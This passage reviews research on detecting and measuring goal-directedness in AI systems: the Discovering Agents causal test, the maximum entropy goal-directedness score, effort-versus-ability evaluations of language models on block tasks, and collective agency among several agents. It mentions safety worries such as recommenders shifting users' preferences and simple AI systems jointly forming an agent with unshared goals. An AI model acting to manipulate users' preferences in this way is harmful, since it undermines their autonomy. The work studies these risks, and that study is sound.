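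MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, although MacDermott and Everitt also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*. They describe a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or right, moves, and either gets the cheese or does not. They show that one can draw this example with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included, even though the two versions are essentially the same causal model. Researchers can also misjudge which variables are mechanism variables and which are object-level. Kenton and colleagues note that an earlier paper by Eric Langlois and Everitt caused some confusion by drawing a policy as if it were an object-level variable.

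Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, but pointed to the slot-machine example in the paper's Appendix B, which shows how to get that division from a repeated game. This answer is convincing for a mouse that an experimenter keeps putting back in the same small world.

The appendix is less helpful for something that happens only once, such as the negotiation of a particular treaty. One can imagine the negotiation being repeated, but one must then decide what stays the same each time, which is the division the appendix was meant to supply. Real repetitions are sometimes available, as when engineers retrain a system in a changed environment or generations of ants fight battles. But these repetitions include the creation process, so one cannot use them to tell whether the finished system or the individual ant is a proper agent.

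The language model with the heater raises the same difficulty. If a round is a whole session, the message about the heater is an observation within that round. If a round is a single decision about the heater, the message reports a change to a mechanism, because the change holds for all later rounds. Everitt's reply therefore still requires a choice, but about rounds rather than variables, which is often easier.

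### Cost and practical value

The method could also be slow. Kenton estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but this leaves out the settings of the other variables. If all N variables are yes-or-no, the experimenter may have to check up to N(N−1) × 2^(N−2) cases, which is 480 for six variables and almost 100 million for twenty.

The procedure can stop early when it finds a link, but it has to try every setting before it can conclude there is none. Mechanisms usually have more than two settings. For example, a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes can depend on them in 256 deterministic ways. For a learning system, each new setting of a mechanism may require another training run.

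If this is too demanding, Kenton suggested, one could merge variables. He expected that merging would not affect whether the method finds any agents, though it might change how many it finds and which variables it labels as decisions or utilities. He had no results on this, and the paper allows that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds agents. It must in the extreme case where only the mouse's decision remains in the model, because the mouse then has nothing to respond to.

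Everitt gave a different defence. In his view, the work's main value is conceptual clarification, and it is "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist. The paper's best examples support him, since Kenton and colleagues analysed the recommender and the actor-critic system by reasoning about what would happen if a mechanism changed, without running experiments. But in the preprint they also advertised an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data, and Everitt's defence gives that claim little support. MacDermott and colleagues call the algorithm theoretical rather than practical.

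In his 2024 thesis, Carey similarly considers causal models of incentives in general a successful way of organising ideas about AI safety. Researchers have used instrumental control incentives to describe various worries about "delicate" parts of the world, such as users' preferences, and to show that many proposed remedies work by making the system ignore some of its effects.

He calls the application to the design of safe AI a partial success so far. His examples include a toy recommender that changes users' preferences less and an adaptation of the incentive concept to language models. He says there are few such applications partly because designers need to know how users' preferences develop or what causal model the AI system uses, and most leading systems do not use explicit causal models.

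Carey mentions *Discovering Agents* as a possible way to decide which variables are decisions, but repeats that the answer depends on what one treats as a mechanism. He recommends that future work start from a safety problem, such as keeping AI systems under human control, and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and looking for applications later.

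## Later work that measures goal-directedness by degree

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues' test classifies a variable as either a decision or not. MacDermott and colleagues name that paper as the inspiration for *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, but they replace the yes-or-no classification with a score. They think a score is closer to Dennett's view that we may treat a system as having goals to the extent that this helps us predict it.

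Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal. MEG needs no mechanism variables, so it avoids the labelling problem. The analyst adds the goal to the graph as a hypothesis.

### How the score works

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the score with their mouse that sees where the cheese is before it moves. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and there is no ice. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

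1. For each level of success that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
2. From these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the mouse does.
3. Subtract the score of a uniform guess.

The first step is to assume as little as possible about the mouse's behaviour beyond how often it reaches the cheese. For example, a mouse could reach the cheese 80% of the time by going towards it every time it is on the right and 60% of the time it is on the left. But the most random way to get the same result is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side it is on.

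For the second step, the accuracy of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the mouse took. The best predictor of this mouse is the policy that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and its accuracy is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A uniform guess gives each direction a probability of one half, so its accuracy is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese can be predicted perfectly, with an accuracy of log 1 = 0, so its MEG is 0.69.

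In general, the score adds up these differences over all of a system's decisions:

MEG = max E[Σ (log m(D) − log(1/n))]

Here m(D) is the probability that the predicting policy assigns to the action given what the agent observes, and n is the number of available actions. The maximum is over the policies from the first step.

When there is a single decision, these policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how rational the agent is. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action. For the 80% mouse, β is log 2. An algorithm can find the best β by raising it when the real policy achieves more utility than the predicted one and lowering it when it achieves less.

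Doubling every utility leaves MEG unchanged, because β halves. MEG is zero for a system that acts at random or cannot affect the goal. It is highest when there is only one optimal policy and the system follows it. This maximum is higher for problems with more decisions or more options, so comparing raw scores from problems of different sizes would be misleading.

A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score.

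If the goal is unknown, the analyst takes the highest score over a set of possible utility functions. A high score does not show that the system values something for its own sake, because things it wants only as a means can also score high. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through some intermediate variables, those variables score at least as high as the target. In the icy example from *Discovering Agents*, the mouse's position must score at least as high as the cheese, although Kenton and colleagues' test labels the position a chance variable. The theorem is useful in practice because evidence of a distant goal should already show up in variables that are easier to observe.

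### Scores in a small grid world

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it upwards. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured an optimal policy's MEG in each version, first for the true reward and then for the best-fitting goal that a small neural network could find.

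| Goal squares | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They say the known-goal scores are lower because the task is easier, and when many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. However, the known-goal score rises again with the fourth square. The unknown-goal score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, which looks like pursuing a narrower goal.

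The unknown-goal figures are lower bounds, because the search can get stuck before it finds the best-fitting goal. This probably explains why the one-square version scores lower with an unknown goal than with the true one.

In another experiment, the policy took a random action some fraction of the time. With 10% random actions, it scored 2.4 for the known goal and 26.1 for an unknown one. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 70% they were 0.003 and 0.10. Noise lowers both scores, but a little noise seems to lower the known-goal score far more. A likely reason is that the predicted policies make fewer mistakes where mistakes do more harm, whereas this policy acted randomly as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

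### A lucky rock

The rock that blocks a pipe by accident shows where the score and the causal test disagree. Neither paper does the following calculation, but it follows from the definition of MEG. Suppose a rock could have any of eight sizes and only one of them blocks the pipe. Treat the rock's size as its decision and a blocked pipe as its goal. If the rock happens to have the right size, the policy "always be this size" is the only optimal one and predicts the rock perfectly. The rock's MEG is

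log 1 − log(1/8) = log 8 ≈ 2.08,

which is the maximum. The causal test rejects the rock because it does not adapt.

MacDermott and colleagues concede that a system's MEG may not hold outside the conditions in which it was observed. They suggest also calculating MEG under interventions, but leave this to future work. Doing so would help with the example of the rock that blocks a pipe. If the pipe has one of eight equally likely widths, and each width requires a different size of rock, then a rock of fixed size blocks the pipe one time in eight. A rock of random size would do so just as often, so the fixed rock's MEG falls to zero. A plumber who cuts a rock to fit each pipe still scores log 8.

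The original score is less absurd as a measure of evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading it. On that reading, the supposed goal predicts the rock's size eight times as well as a random guess. Someone who already thought that rocks almost never have goals should still think so. A high score from one set of conditions is not enough to identify an agent.

A system's MEG score also depends on the choice of variables. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if the supposed goal can be its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. Calculating MEG requires running many policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

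### Effort and ability in language models

A low MEG can mean that a system does not pursue the goal or that it is bad at pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

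The mouse reaches the cheese 80% of the time, while random moves would succeed 50% of the time. If other tests show that the mouse can always smell where the cheese is, its score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If it smells the location correctly only 80% of the time, its score is 0.3/0.3 = 1, because it does as well as it can. An analyst who records only where the cheese is and where the mouse goes would calculate a MEG of 0.19 in both cases.

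Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers despite random disturbances and distracting text. A fourth task combined all of these demands.

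To estimate full ability, they tested each skill separately. For the tallest tower, they measured how accurately a model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated a builder that made errors of this size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but no model clearly reached full goal-directedness on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers.

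The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly general about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring it up to its estimated ability. The Gemini models usually did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps in one conversation, so the longer conversation did not fully explain the shortfall either.

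These results are good evidence that a model's performance does not always reflect its effort. The main weakness is the assumption that a model uses its full ability on the short tests. If it also stops early there, its score will be too high. A low score might also reflect a different goal, such as keeping answers short, which developers often train models to do. The method assumes that the model is the agent and that the prompt gives the goal, so it cannot replace a test for finding agents.

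### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and another model might fit equally well.

Some of their counterexamples to MEG are unconvincing. In one, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way for the mouse to pursue it as any other. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In both cases every policy earns the same utility, so MEG is zero for all of them. That seems right, because the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence about whether it wants the cheese or the black hole.

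Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse's goal could be to get this piece of cheese, to get any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The same problem appears in the CliffWorld results, where a policy that was optimal for four goal squares fitted a narrower goal better than it fitted its actual reward.

Experiments can settle some of these questions. For example, Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a replacement piece of cheese, and one could test this by replacing the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' test works in this way. But no set of experiments can rule out every more detailed goal, so researchers have to choose which goals to compare. It seems that the answer depends on this choice, but that the system's behaviour determines the answer once the choice is made. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical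 tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions.

They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a reason not to look for goals in raw weights, but researchers can also examine a network's activity while it works.

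Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, evaluated the goal-directedness of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, as it navigated grid mazes. They decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, which placed the model and its destination within about two squares of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58% would have been correct on the decoded map. The model may therefore have been pursuing its goal with wrong beliefs about the maze.

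An imprecise decoded map will make some mistaken moves look correct by chance, so the 58% figure is probably too high. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded map (87% against 83%). The probes also show where the model represents its destination, but not that it wants to get there. The behavioural tests found a competing influence, as the model picked up a useless key in 17% of the runs where the maze contained one.

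There are theoretical reasons to expect capable agents to have such internal models. Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that robust generalisation requires a causal model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can achieve many different multi-step goals, one can recover a predictive model of its environment from the agent's choices alone. This does not work for agents that can achieve only immediate goals.

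### When several agents count as one

MEG and the language-model evaluation both start with one candidate agent, while *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* examines when a group of agents counts as a single agent. It is motivated by the risk that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has individually.

The paper takes the actor-critic puzzle from Kenton and colleagues and also uses mechanised graphs. Its criterion compares a detailed model of the group with a simpler model that has one agent. There are two ways to calculate the effect of changing the members' incentives. One is to work out how all the members respond and then summarise the result. The other is to translate the change into the simpler model and work out how the single agent responds. If the two calculations always agree, the simpler model is a valid abstraction. The group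 is then a collective agent if the single agent responds rationally to some utility function.

This alone would be too easy to satisfy, because anything that is indifferent between all outcomes is rational. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in response to its environment, much as Kenton and colleagues require. It proves that, under some technical conditions, parts that never adapt to anything cannot together form a non-trivial agent.

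The result can also depend on how the members reason. The paper mostly assumes that each member makes the best response to the others' policies, but an appendix shows that some groups count as one agent only under a different assumption. Mechanised graphs are useful for stating such differences. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses them to describe causal decision theory as intervening on an action, evidential decision theory as treating the action as evidence, and functional decision theory as intervening on the decision rule.

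*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* measures collective agency by degree in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens vote on how much their country may pollute. They benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the world's total. The experiment changes what individual citizens want, then tests how well treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences predicts its pollution. A neural network learns to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the country's.

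The baseline prediction is that pollution will stay the same. When countries used the median vote, treating them as agents reduced the prediction error by 89%. The reduction was 95% under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, treating countries as agents increased the error by 9%.

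This fits the intuition that a country is more like an agent when its decisions reflect its citizens' preferences in a regular way. The simulation is only a proof of concept, and it assumes that a country's utility function has the same form as a citizen's. The poor result for random dictatorship could also mean that the network failed to learn a translation that exists.
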